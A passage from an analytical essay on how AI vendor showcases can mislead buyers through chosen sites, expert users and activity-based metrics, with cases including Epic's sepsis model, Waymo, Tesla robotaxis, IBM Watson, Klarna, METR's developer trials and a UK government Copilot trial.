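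The four sites still differed in ways that matter to a buyer. To catch 60% of the remaining sepsis cases, Michigan would have to send an alert at a risk score of 14, but Emory could wait until 37. A hospital that copied Emory's setting might miss many patients. At these settings, between 13% and 26% of patients who triggered an alert went on to develop sepsis. The two highest AUROC scores came from the systems where sepsis was rarest and half of all visits lasted about five hours or less, probably because a model can easily rank someone with a minor complaint below someone who is critically ill.

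In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

### Where approved medical AI was tested

Epic did report a number of sites. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford University looked for the same information in the public summaries of 130 medical AI devices that the FDA had approved between 2015 and 2020. For 93 devices, the summary did not report testing at more than one site. Only 41 summaries gave the number of sites, and 12 of those devices had been tested at just one or two. Wu's team also trained models to detect collapsed lungs, using X-rays from three hospital systems, and found that the models did substantially worse on X-rays from a system other than the one they were trained on.

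A company may have tested its device at more than one hospital even if the summary omits the number of sites. Either way, the summary gives a hospital deciding whether to buy the device no evidence of wider testing. Reporting was still incomplete in 2025, when Daniel Windecker and colleagues examined 903 approved devices in *JAMA Network Open*. The public documents described a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24%), and did not specify for the other 180.

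### Waymo's complete count on chosen roads

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has a record that avoids most of the faults of a showcase. US regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated cars since 2021, so Waymo cannot publicise its good trips and keep quiet about its crashes. It also publishes the number of miles its cars have driven, so others can calculate a crash rate. In November 2026 Fortune reported on Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to that June, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

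This is strong evidence that the cars are much safer than human drivers in the places where they operate. However, Waymo chose those places. It built its early record in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where snow is rare, and it decides which roads its cars may use. Comparing the cars with people who drive in the same areas is fair, but it cannot show how the cars would do in a Minneapolis winter. Another 270 million miles in the same cities would make the estimate more precise, but would not show that either.

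A new kind of road can bring new problems for driverless cars, as freeways did for Waymo. The company began taking members of the public on driverless freeway rides in late 2025. On 11 November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars kept operating on city streets.

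The freeway incidents are compatible with the 82% figure. A driverless car can be far safer than a human driver on average and still handle a freeway closure badly, and a rare situation will hardly change an average over 270 million miles. A city considering a driverless service should therefore ask which roads and weather the miles came from, as well as how many there were.

### When early sites are harder

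The correlation in Olsen's formula can also be negative, in which case the chosen sites make a product look worse than it is. For example, the companies most eager to buy a support agent may be those whose customer service is worst. Allcott notes that organisations willing to test a new programme may already have several good ones, so another adds little. In medicine, Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, points out that researchers often first try a new treatment on very ill patients, which can make it look more dangerous than it would be for most people.

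The best measured case comes from American schools. In *Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly* (2016), Bell, Olsen and colleagues took the lists of school districts from 11 education studies, none of which had chosen its districts at random. They estimated what each study would have found if it had used its districts to evaluate Reading First, a federal reading programme. On average, the estimated effect would have been 0.10 standard deviations lower than the effect across the wider population of districts, which they consider a substantial bias.

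Olsen (2022), in *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies*, explains that many school districts refuse to take part, so researchers approach those that seem likely to agree or that can supply many pupils. The resulting samples contain too many large, urban and disadvantaged districts. This can make a programme look better or worse, depending on whom it helps most. The same districts that understated the effect of Reading First might overstate the effect of another programme.

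Sometimes the choice of sites shows no clear bias in either direction. *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations* reviewed pilots of employment and welfare policies in England and found that districts likely to enhance a policy's effect were no more likely to be included than others. Only about four in ten studies reported which characteristics they had used to choose their districts, so readers of most of the studies could not have checked for such bias.

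These cases show that results from early sites don't always overstate how well a product works. A company that has tested its product at difficult sites and published all the results may deserve more credit than its average suggests. The cases still don't give a buyer a reason to trust a showcase, because a vendor may well try its product at hard sites but decides which sites to write about after it knows the results.

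The choice of which results to publish can easily outweigh the choice of which customers to start with. Suppose the support agent's first 40 customers were difficult ones that gained only 5 percentage points on average, compared with 10 points for all customers, and that their gains are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company publishes the best eight of the 40, their average gain will be about 19 points. The company could truthfully say that it started with its hardest customers, but the published average would still be almost twice the average for all customers.

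## Famous and expert users

The fourth premise is that the user in a showcase resembles the target population. This is often false, because vendors like to publicise leading scientists, top hospitals and well-known enthusiasts. Such users differ from ordinary ones in skill, vendor support, stake in the outcome and reputation.

### What each difference changes

Skill changes the result itself. A skilled user gives the system the facts it needs and notices when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model is wrong on a share e of tasks, and the user catches a share d of those errors. The user will then act on a wrong answer in this share of tasks:

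e(1 − d)

If a model is wrong 20% of the time, an expert who catches 90% of its errors acts on a wrong answer 2% of the time, while a novice who uses the same model and catches 10% of its errors does so 18% of the time.

Extra help from the vendor, such as early access, more computing power or an engineer on site, also changes the result. Unlike skill, this help is sometimes for sale. If the support agent's vendor sent engineers to update the help pages of its eight showcase customers, a ninth customer could get the same gain by paying for the same work. A story that doesn't mention the engineers therefore understates the price of that gain.

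A user's stake in the outcome mostly affects what they report. Someone who owns the vendor's shares, or whose research programme depends on its product, may publish the good results and play down the bad ones. Advertising law sometimes requires vendors to disclose such ties. A stake can also affect the results themselves a little, because a person who wants the system to succeed will try a tenth prompt where others would give up after the second.

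Experts can misjudge a tool even when they have no reason to overpraise it. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since, and METR's later estimates suggested a real speed-up. The developers' mistake is still a good reason to prefer measurements to experts' impressions.

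A user's reputation mainly affects how people receive the report, but it also has some value as evidence. When Terence Tao confirms that an AI system has proved something, the proof is very probably correct, because he is able to check it and has a lot to lose by being careless. His confirmation supports the claim that the result was as described, but it gives no reason to think that a less able user would have got the proof out of the model or recognised it as a proof.

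These differences tend to occur together. A vendor has more reason to send an engineer to a famous customer than to an obscure one, so a famous name is also a reason to suspect extra help. An expert's contribution can also be hard to separate from the system's, as in the dispute over the CRISPR-like enzyme.

### The same model with ordinary users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of what ordinary users lose. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults who together matched the make-up of the UK population. Each read one or two of ten medical scenarios, written as though the reader were the patient. They then chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four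 others had listed the relevant conditions.

Three groups each used one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and significantly worse at naming conditions.

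The transcripts show where the models' knowledge got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss came largely from users leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later. The second loss came when users chose among the model's suggestions. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but users included it in their final answer in fewer than half of those. The models typically suggested about two conditions, of which about a third were correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate.

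The users and the model both caused problems. Two people described almost the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to the model, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Saying that the models scored 94.9% "alone" is slightly misleading, because doctors wrote the scenarios and so gave the models a complete and orderly account of each case. The figure is closer to what a model can do when an expert describes the problem, which is also what a showcase with an expert user measures.

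Vendors cannot easily estimate the loss without recruiting real people. Bean and colleagues used a language model to simulate patients, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to the human participants' scores. Models' results on medical licensing exam questions predicted the participants' scores no better. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while people using that model scored below 20% on the scenario.

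The study has two important limits. Participants were paid £2.25 to read about imaginary illnesses, whereas real patients know their own symptoms and care much more about the answer. The data are also from August to October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best ones. A newer model that asked about missing symptoms could prevent much of the first loss. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users will benefit. The 34.5% figure is a poor estimate for current models, but the study is strong evidence that the gap between a well-briefed model and an ordinary user can be very large.

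### When experts gain more, and when they gain less

Experts in a subject are not always good at using AI in it, and their knowledge can lead them to overrule right answers as well as wrong ones. Bean and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one of radiologists reading chest X-rays and one of physicians making diagnoses, in which doctors with AI help did worse than the AI alone.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians made 736 pairs of decisions on skin conditions. The researchers did not warn them that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but it also led them to rely on it when they should not have. A showcase about a specialist who caught a model's mistake may therefore be unrepresentative even of specialists.

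In some jobs, beginners gain the most from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, they solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved most, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. A vendor that had publicised only the best workers' results would have made its product look worse than it was.

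Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor based on GPT-4. The mentor made no difference on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better, and those whose businesses had been struggling did about 8% worse.

The kind of help probably explains much of the difference. The support assistant suggested specific replies to individual customers, and it had learned from the conversations of the company's best workers. The mentor gave general business advice, and the owners had to judge which parts suited them. Expert users are therefore most likely to make a product look too good when they have to judge its output. The invented company's agent answers customers directly, so the skill that matters belongs to the staff who set it up and check its answers.

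The research company Active Site ran a trial of laboratory tasks with 153 people who had little lab experience. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain, although the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Models of that period already did very well on written biology tests, so the obstacle was putting their advice into practice in the lab.

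None of these studies gave experts and novices the same current model and the same problems in mathematics or science, which would be the most direct test of showcases like OpenAI's. Researchers could run that test by recording each person's answer before and after they see the model's. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) used that design for clinical questions, with models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

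### How vendors pick reference customers

Business vendors relied on famous users long before modern AI. Marketing researchers use the term "reference customer" for a customer whom a vendor uses to persuade others. For *Reference-Oriented Marketing Approach*, Jalkala and Salminen (2008) interviewed 27 managers at three industrial suppliers, one of which sold information technology, about how they find and keep such customers.

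The first reference in a new market is the hardest to get, so the suppliers offered potential first customers lower prices, extra guarantees, additional support or joint research. When entering a new market, one manager said, "we want the new reference, and we are ready to pay for it".

The suppliers' most important references were typically large customers that were also close partners. These customers needed the resources and commitment to maintain what they had bought, and they had to be interested in acting as references. Before proposing a visit to an installation, one regional manager would ask the service staff how it was going and whether it was a good reference.

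Suppliers then look after these customers by sending senior managers to visit and doing joint development work that keeps their installations up to date. These practices make commercial sense and are not dishonest. But by the time a prospective buyer hears from a reference customer, the supplier has checked that things are going well, and the customer may have had more help and better maintenance than the buyer will get.

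The managers also found it hard to put numbers on the benefits, partly because customers did not want competitors to learn their costs. A success story may therefore lack the figures a buyer needs for an innocent reason.

Jalkala and Salminen, in *The Practices and Functions of Customer Reference Marketing*, reported from 38 interviews at four companies that suppliers use references partly to gain "status-transfer effects", in which a customer's standing raises its supplier's. *Defining, measuring, and managing business reference value* (2013) used data from a financial-services firm and a telecommunications firm, and found that how persuasive a reference was depended on the client's size, the length of the relationship, the reference's format and its "congruency", or fit. It also found that the most persuasive clients were not the ones worth most to the vendor as customers.

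Two of those factors have opposite effects. Long-standing clients have had the most time to learn the product, and dissatisfied ones have had the most time to leave, so those who remain probably have a better experience than a new buyer will. But if buyers give more weight to references from clients like themselves, they already allow for some of the differences between users.

### IBM's Watson at two famous cancer hospitals

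IBM's Watson became famous by winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In March 2012, according to a Forbes report quoted by Best Practice AI, IBM and New York's Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center agreed to build software for sale to hospitals that would search medical papers and help doctors choose cancer treatments. This became Watson for Oncology. IBM had a separate project with MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The Texas Tribune (2013) reported that the two had announced a tool called the Oncology Expert Advisor, which would draw on patients' records and the medical literature to advise doctors.

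The Houston project made an attractive showcase. TMC's *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight* (2014) compared its spirit to that of the first moon landing, and pictured Courtney DiNardo, a leukaemia specialist, using Watson while consulting with patients and colleagues.

In early 2017 the University of Texas published an audit of the project, which had cost $62.1 million. CIO reported that almost $40 million had gone to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all of it without the board's approval. The hospital was not using the tool in its clinics. According to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*, nobody had adapted it to the hospital's new patient-record system, so it could not work with current data.

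Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* notes that IBM called the pilot a success and that the auditors did not assess the tool's scientific or functional capabilities. The audit is therefore not evidence that the tool gave bad advice. The case is more useful as a warning against reading too much into a famous user's involvement. Readers in 2014 saw a specialist at a leading hospital with the tool, but that hospital never made it part of ordinary care. An average hospital, with less money and fewer specialists, had even less reason to expect that it could.

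More than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, according to a STAT report quoted by Best Practice AI. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering trained the product and lent it their name. In 2018 STAT reported, citing internal IBM documents, that they had trained it on small numbers of invented cases, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. The documents also described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations.

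Other hospitals compared Watson's recommendations with those of their own specialists.

| Where | Patients | Agreement with local specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Manipal hospital, Bangalore | 638 with breast cancer | 93% |
| Gil Medical Center, South Korea | 656 with colon cancer | 49% |
| A study in China | 362 with various cancers | 73% overall, 12% for stomach cancer |

Watson's rate of agreement with specialists does not measure its accuracy, since either could have been wrong. Some disagreement came from differences in local practice. For example, doctors in East Asia commonly treat stomach cancer with S-1, a drug that US regulators have not approved. A demonstration in New York would miss such differences, because a system that has learned the preferences of one hospital's doctors will suit those doctors. IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022, and today's language models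 work very differently, so these figures are no guide to current medical AI.

### Tesla's invited riders

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025 with about ten cars. The users' skill hardly mattered, because passengers do not drive. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the passengers were prominent Tesla-friendly influencers who had travelled to Austin for the launch. The Express Tribune reported in *Tesla's 'Robotaxi' won't be driverless, set to launch with 'human monitors'* that Tesla had also invited selected investors. According to *Tesla invites Robotaxi Early Access riders for 22nd June launch in Austin*, on the fan site Tesla Oracle, almost all of those invited had tested early versions of the company's driving software.

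These riders had a stake in the outcome and a large audience. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Launches Long-Promised Robotaxi Service for Select Riders* (2025) reported that one rider, who streamed a trip of just over ten minutes, called it "smooth". Some faults still became public. Rob Maurer, a podcaster and Tesla investor, posted a video in which his car abandoned a left turn and briefly drove on the wrong side of the road. The US road-safety regulator contacted Tesla about such videos within a day or so.

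The larger problem was that the riders could not have seen enough driving to judge whether the cars were safe. Fortune (2026) estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026 and had 14 crashes, or about one every 57,000 miles. At that rate, 1,000 trips of five miles each would have about an 8% chance of including a crash. Even impartial riders who posted every trip would almost certainly have reported a safe service.

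The cars also had extra help on all of those miles, because Tesla limited the service to part of Austin and put an employee in the front passenger seat. Electrek later found that a safety monitor was present in all 17 crashes Tesla reported between July 2025 and March 2026.

The robotaxis probably crash more often than human drivers, but how much more is uncertain. Tesla reports one minor collision every 229,000 miles for people driving its cars, which makes the robotaxis appear to crash four times as often. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) puts the average for all human drivers at about one every 200,000 miles, including unreported bumps. But the robotaxi reports include very small collisions, some of them caused by other drivers, and the robotaxis drove only in a city.

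Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In July, Compton (2026) reported the company's description of its record without them in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. An analyst who writes as Motorhead (2026) counted 24 driverless crashes in the regulator's data through September, including about three a month from May to July, in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. Both statements can be true if none of the crashes before the July announcement was "notable", but Tesla decides which incidents count as notable.

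Motorhead puts the driverless distance through September at nearly 2 million miles, or roughly one crash every 80,000 miles. That rate looks better than the one with monitors, but the routes and conditions have also changed. Many of the crashes were trivial. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes contact with an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour and with a pothole at 5 miles per hour, though another low-speed crash sent someone to hospital.

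The fuller data also revealed help that a passenger might not notice. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, found five crashes in which a remote employee was driving the car, and noted that every remote takeover in the data had ended in a collision. That is much less damning than it sounds, because the data consist of crash reports and would not include a takeover that ended safely. The five cases prove that remote driving happens, but critics who treat them as a failure rate don't have the total number of remote takeovers. The launch videos also lacked a total against which to judge the rides they showed.

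A famous user's account can also make a system look worse than it is. In November 2026 the broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson booked two rides in Texas for a newspaper column. Potter reports in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* that the first car never moved, and that Clarkson said the second ran red lights and kept driving when it reached his destination. He booked the rides himself, which makes them better evidence than rides arranged by Tesla. But he makes his living from entertaining complaints, and Tesla once sued the BBC over his review of one of its cars. Two rides are also far too few to estimate a failure rate.

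### Whether ordinary users catch up

Defenders of expert showcases can reply that an expert shows what everyone will soon be able to do, because the skill needed today will be built into the product or most people will pick it up.

There is good evidence that this can happen. The support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied passed on the best workers' methods to beginners. Workers who had used it kept some of their improvement when the software was down, so they had learned from it. In mathematics, most of OpenAI's October 2026 results came from single prompts, which left much less for an expert user to do than the GPT-5 case studies had a year earlier. Tesla's service began with invited riders and now takes bookings from the public.

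Better models also narrow the gap even if users learn nothing. When a model is wrong 20% of the time, the expert in the earlier example acts on a wrong answer in 2% of tasks and the novice in 18%, a gap of 16 percentage points. If the model is wrong 2% of the time and each user still catches the same share of errors as before, the gap falls to 1.6 points.

The evidence against the reply mostly concerns how long catching up takes. ChatGPT had been available for almost two years when Bean and colleagues collected their data, and participants still left out symptoms and passed over good suggestions. However, each participant worked through at most two scenarios, so the study could not show how much they would have improved with practice. That would take an experiment in which the same people use the same tool many times. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm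 Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design such experiments.

Catching up will probably be quicker for some skills than others. A model can learn to ask for missing facts, so skill at describing a problem should matter less over time. Skill at spotting errors will matter less wherever software can check the answer, as Lean does for proofs. It will probably remain important in medicine and business advice, where no program can certify an answer and even professionals miss mistakes, as the physicians' false reliance shows.

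Before signing a contract, a company considering the support agent could find out at modest cost how much of this matters to it. Its own staff could install the agent and check its answers for a month, with only the help that the contract includes.

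## Which outcomes are measured, and for how long

A showcase with a typical user at a typical site can still mislead if the vendor measured something other than what the buyer cares about, or stopped measuring before the benefit faded. The fifth premise is that the vendor did neither. Readers can sometimes test this premise from the published figures, which often show what the vendor counted.

### Four kinds of outcome

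Activity is how much a system does, such as the number of requests it handles. Output is what its owner gains from that activity, usually time or money. Quality is how good the work is. Lasting effects are the gains that remain months or years later. A true figure for one of these is weak evidence about the others, but readers easily mistake one for another.

Suppose a vendor's customer receives 10,000 support requests a month, each of which used to take its staff six minutes. The vendor's AI support agent now handles 8,000 of them. Those would have taken staff 800 hours, and a full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, so the vendor claims on its website that the agent does the work of five people.

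If a quarter of the agent's answers are wrong and staff need ten minutes to correct each one, the corrections take 333 hours a month. If staff also spend 100 hours a month updating the agent's instructions, the net saving is 367 hours, or the work of 2.3 people. The website's figure is the agent's activity converted into hours, and a reader who mistakes it for output will overestimate the saving by a factor of two.

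Poor quality can even make output look better. If everyone who gets a wrong answer gives up instead of writing again, staff have nothing to correct and the time saved nearly doubles, to 700 hours. Some of those customers might then leave when their contracts come up for renewal, after the one month measured. A sampling plan needs a follow-up period long enough to catch such losses.

### Klarna's customer service assistant

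Klarna is a Swedish payments company known for "buy now, pay later" loans. On 27 February 2024, it announced the first month's results from a customer service assistant that runs on OpenAI's models (Klarna, 2024). OpenAI repeats these results in *Klarna*, a customer story on its website.

| Published figure | Kind of outcome | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of customer service chats | Activity | How many ended with the problem solved |
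| The work of 700 full-time agents | Activity, converted into labour | How many fewer agents Klarna paid for |
| $40 million more profit in 2024 | Output, as a forecast | Whether it happened |
| Under 2 minutes to resolve a request, down from 11 | Output, for the customer | How much staff time it saved |
| 25% fewer repeat inquiries | Quality, indirectly | Whether customers got their answer or gave up |
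| Satisfaction on par with human agents | Quality | Whether people and the assistant handled similar requests |

The figure of 700 agents seems inconsistent with the 11 minutes that human agents took per request. At 160 hours a month, 700 people work about 6.7 million minutes, or 2.9 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Both figures can be right if each agent handled about four chats at once.

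The drop from 11 minutes to 2 in Klarna's customer service chats greatly benefits customers, but it does not amount to an 80% saving in labour. Human agents often handle several chats at once, so customers wait for replies, whereas the AI assistant answers immediately. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said something close to this in *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors.

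Sequoia Capital describes the $40 million as the yearly saving from replacing 700 contractors, which comes to about $57,000 each. It looks like the same estimate expressed in dollars, so it is not independent confirmation of the 700 either.

The interview also weakens the comparison of quality. About 30% of customers did not use the assistant, most often because they typed "agent" as soon as the chat began. Siemiatkowski also said that the assistant did not yet resolve many complex queries well. The human agents therefore probably handled harder requests, which makes it less impressive that the assistant matched their satisfaction scores. Klarna had also improved its manuals for the assistant, which Siemiatkowski said helped the human agents too, so some of the gains may have come from the better manuals.

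Many people took the figure of 700 to mean 700 redundancies. Siemiatkowski said in the interview that the agents worked for outside contractors with many other clients, and that as far as he knew nobody had lost a job.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight in organising customer service, and that this had lowered quality. The company began hiring human agents again. Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* reported declining service quality and dissatisfied customers. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI, according to Global Payroll Association's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). The same article reports that Siemiatkowski claimed in November 2025 that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

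By February 2026 Klarna was planning two tiers of service, with AI for basic requests and people for what Siemiatkowski called VIP service. Mitchell (2026), in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, reports that the company was recruiting enthusiastic customers to work part-time as agents. Siemiatkowski said satisfaction scores were "through the roof" but gave no figures, and he admitted that "we've focused too much on cost". He repeated that nobody had lost their job, because Klarna had cut outsourcing and not replaced people who left. Mitchell adds that the company had deleted its 2024 press release.

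Critics read these events as a failed attempt to replace people with AI. In Klarna's account, the assistant works and keeps taking on more, while human contact becomes a premium service. The workload figures partly support Klarna's account, since a company that was giving up on its assistant would be unlikely to give it a fifth more work. The critics have a stronger case about quality, because the chief executive conceded the point. But his remarks don't establish whether the assistant gave poor answers or Klarna simply had too few people for the customers who needed one. Klarna would have to publish satisfaction scores over time for each type of request to show which it was.

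Klarna's broader figures don't help much. Quartz reported that in 2025 Klarna credited AI with helping to raise revenue per employee by 46%, to $1 million. The agents whom the assistant replaced mostly worked for contractors, so their departure would not change this figure. Klarna's own workforce fell from about 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000, through layoffs as well as attrition, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. But Klarna announced its large round of layoffs in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Siemiatkowski's figure of fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, reported by Fortune (2026), is only a plan.

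### What developers believed and what METR measured

Klarna could count chats in its own records, but many other showcases rely on users' estimates of how much time they saved. In the METR trial, the best-known test of such estimates, developers thought they were faster with AI but were slower.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real jobs that their projects needed, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each job. Because they had to list the jobs before the toss, they could not make AI look more productive by splitting the same work into more pieces. When allowed to use AI,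 most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

The researchers measured the effect as:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Across 246 jobs averaging two hours, the developers took 19% longer with AI than without it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting an average reduction of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

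The measured times also came from the developers, who noted how long they had spent on each job and usually recorded their screens. Their forecasts of how long each job would take were fairly good too, with correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the difference AI made. They did each job either with AI or without it, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way.

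The trial also shows how activity can rise while output falls. On jobs where AI was allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the job would take. A manager who counted lines would have concluded the tools were helping.

The slowdown may not apply widely. These developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, both of which probably made AI less useful. METR (2025) later wrote that the lesson that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was much more robust than the lesson that AI slows developers down.

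### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect on time taken.

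METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more developers now declined to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

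Unlike a showcase, which leaves out failures, this trial probably left out many of the best successes. Withholding such tasks can hide much of a real gain. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and does nothing for the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds 20 of the 40 tasks that AI helps with, the saving among the remaining 80 is 12.5%. If the developer withholds 30 of them, it is about 7%.

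An outside reanalysis supports that explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI saved developers 6% of their time overall, and 12% on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%, though the highest of many estimates is often partly due to luck.

The refusals show developers valued the tools, but people can value a tool that doesn't save them time. In the first trial, some developers said working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor even though it had slowed them down on average. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so neither trial is a good guide to current agents.

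### When faster work is worth less

Even an accurate measure of time saved can overstate the benefit, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher spends 38 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work and two hours getting AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken 40 hours by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 78 hours, so the researcher seems to be working almost twice as fast. But if the chart is only worth three hours of the researcher's time, the week produced 41 hours' worth of value instead of 40, a gain of 2.5%. Epoch AI made the same point about its own estimates for software engineers, calling the time needed to reproduce AI-assisted work an upper bound on the time saved.

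In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. These figures are self-reported, and the sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

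Records from software companies show a similar gap between activity and output. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which completed code changes rose by 98% and the time spent reviewing them rose by 91%, while measures of what the organisations delivered stayed flat. O'Reilly describes a similar pattern in data from CircleCI, which runs automated tests on new code. Testing activity rose by 59%, but the median team made 7% less progress on its main branch, the version of the code it releases from. A few very active teams could explain part of that difference, and neither dataset proves that AI was the cause. But they show why a vendor's count of code changes is poor evidence that a customer will ship more software.

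### Microsoft 365 Copilot in the British government

Microsoft 365 Copilot adds an AI assistant to Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. From October to December 2024, 20,000 British government employees tried it. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days over a working year.

The figure of 26 minutes saved per day came from a survey that asked people to choose a range for their average daily saving. The analysts took the middle of each range and counted the highest answer, "more than an hour", as 60 minutes, which may understate what the heaviest users gained. Only 7,115 people replied, and if everyone else had saved nothing, the average would have been about nine minutes. That assumption is too pessimistic, since about 80% of licence holders were using Copilot, but it shows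 how much the average depends on people who did not answer. The measurements also covered only three months, and use in Word and Outlook had fallen from its peak by the end.

The Government Digital Service warned readers to look to other research on how estimated time savings translate into real impact. Microsoft described the result as "less time on admin, more time delivering what matters", which turns an estimate of time saved into a claim about how people used that time.

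One participating department, the Department for Business and Trade, looked more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). 300 users kept diaries of the tasks they used Copilot for and estimated how long each would have taken without it. The evaluators adjusted the savings, counting the time as a loss if the user had discarded Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. They also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and a colleague marked the results without knowing which had been produced with Copilot.

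| Task | Reported saving | Saving after adjustment | Time in the test, with and without Copilot (minutes:seconds) | Accuracy out of 5, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
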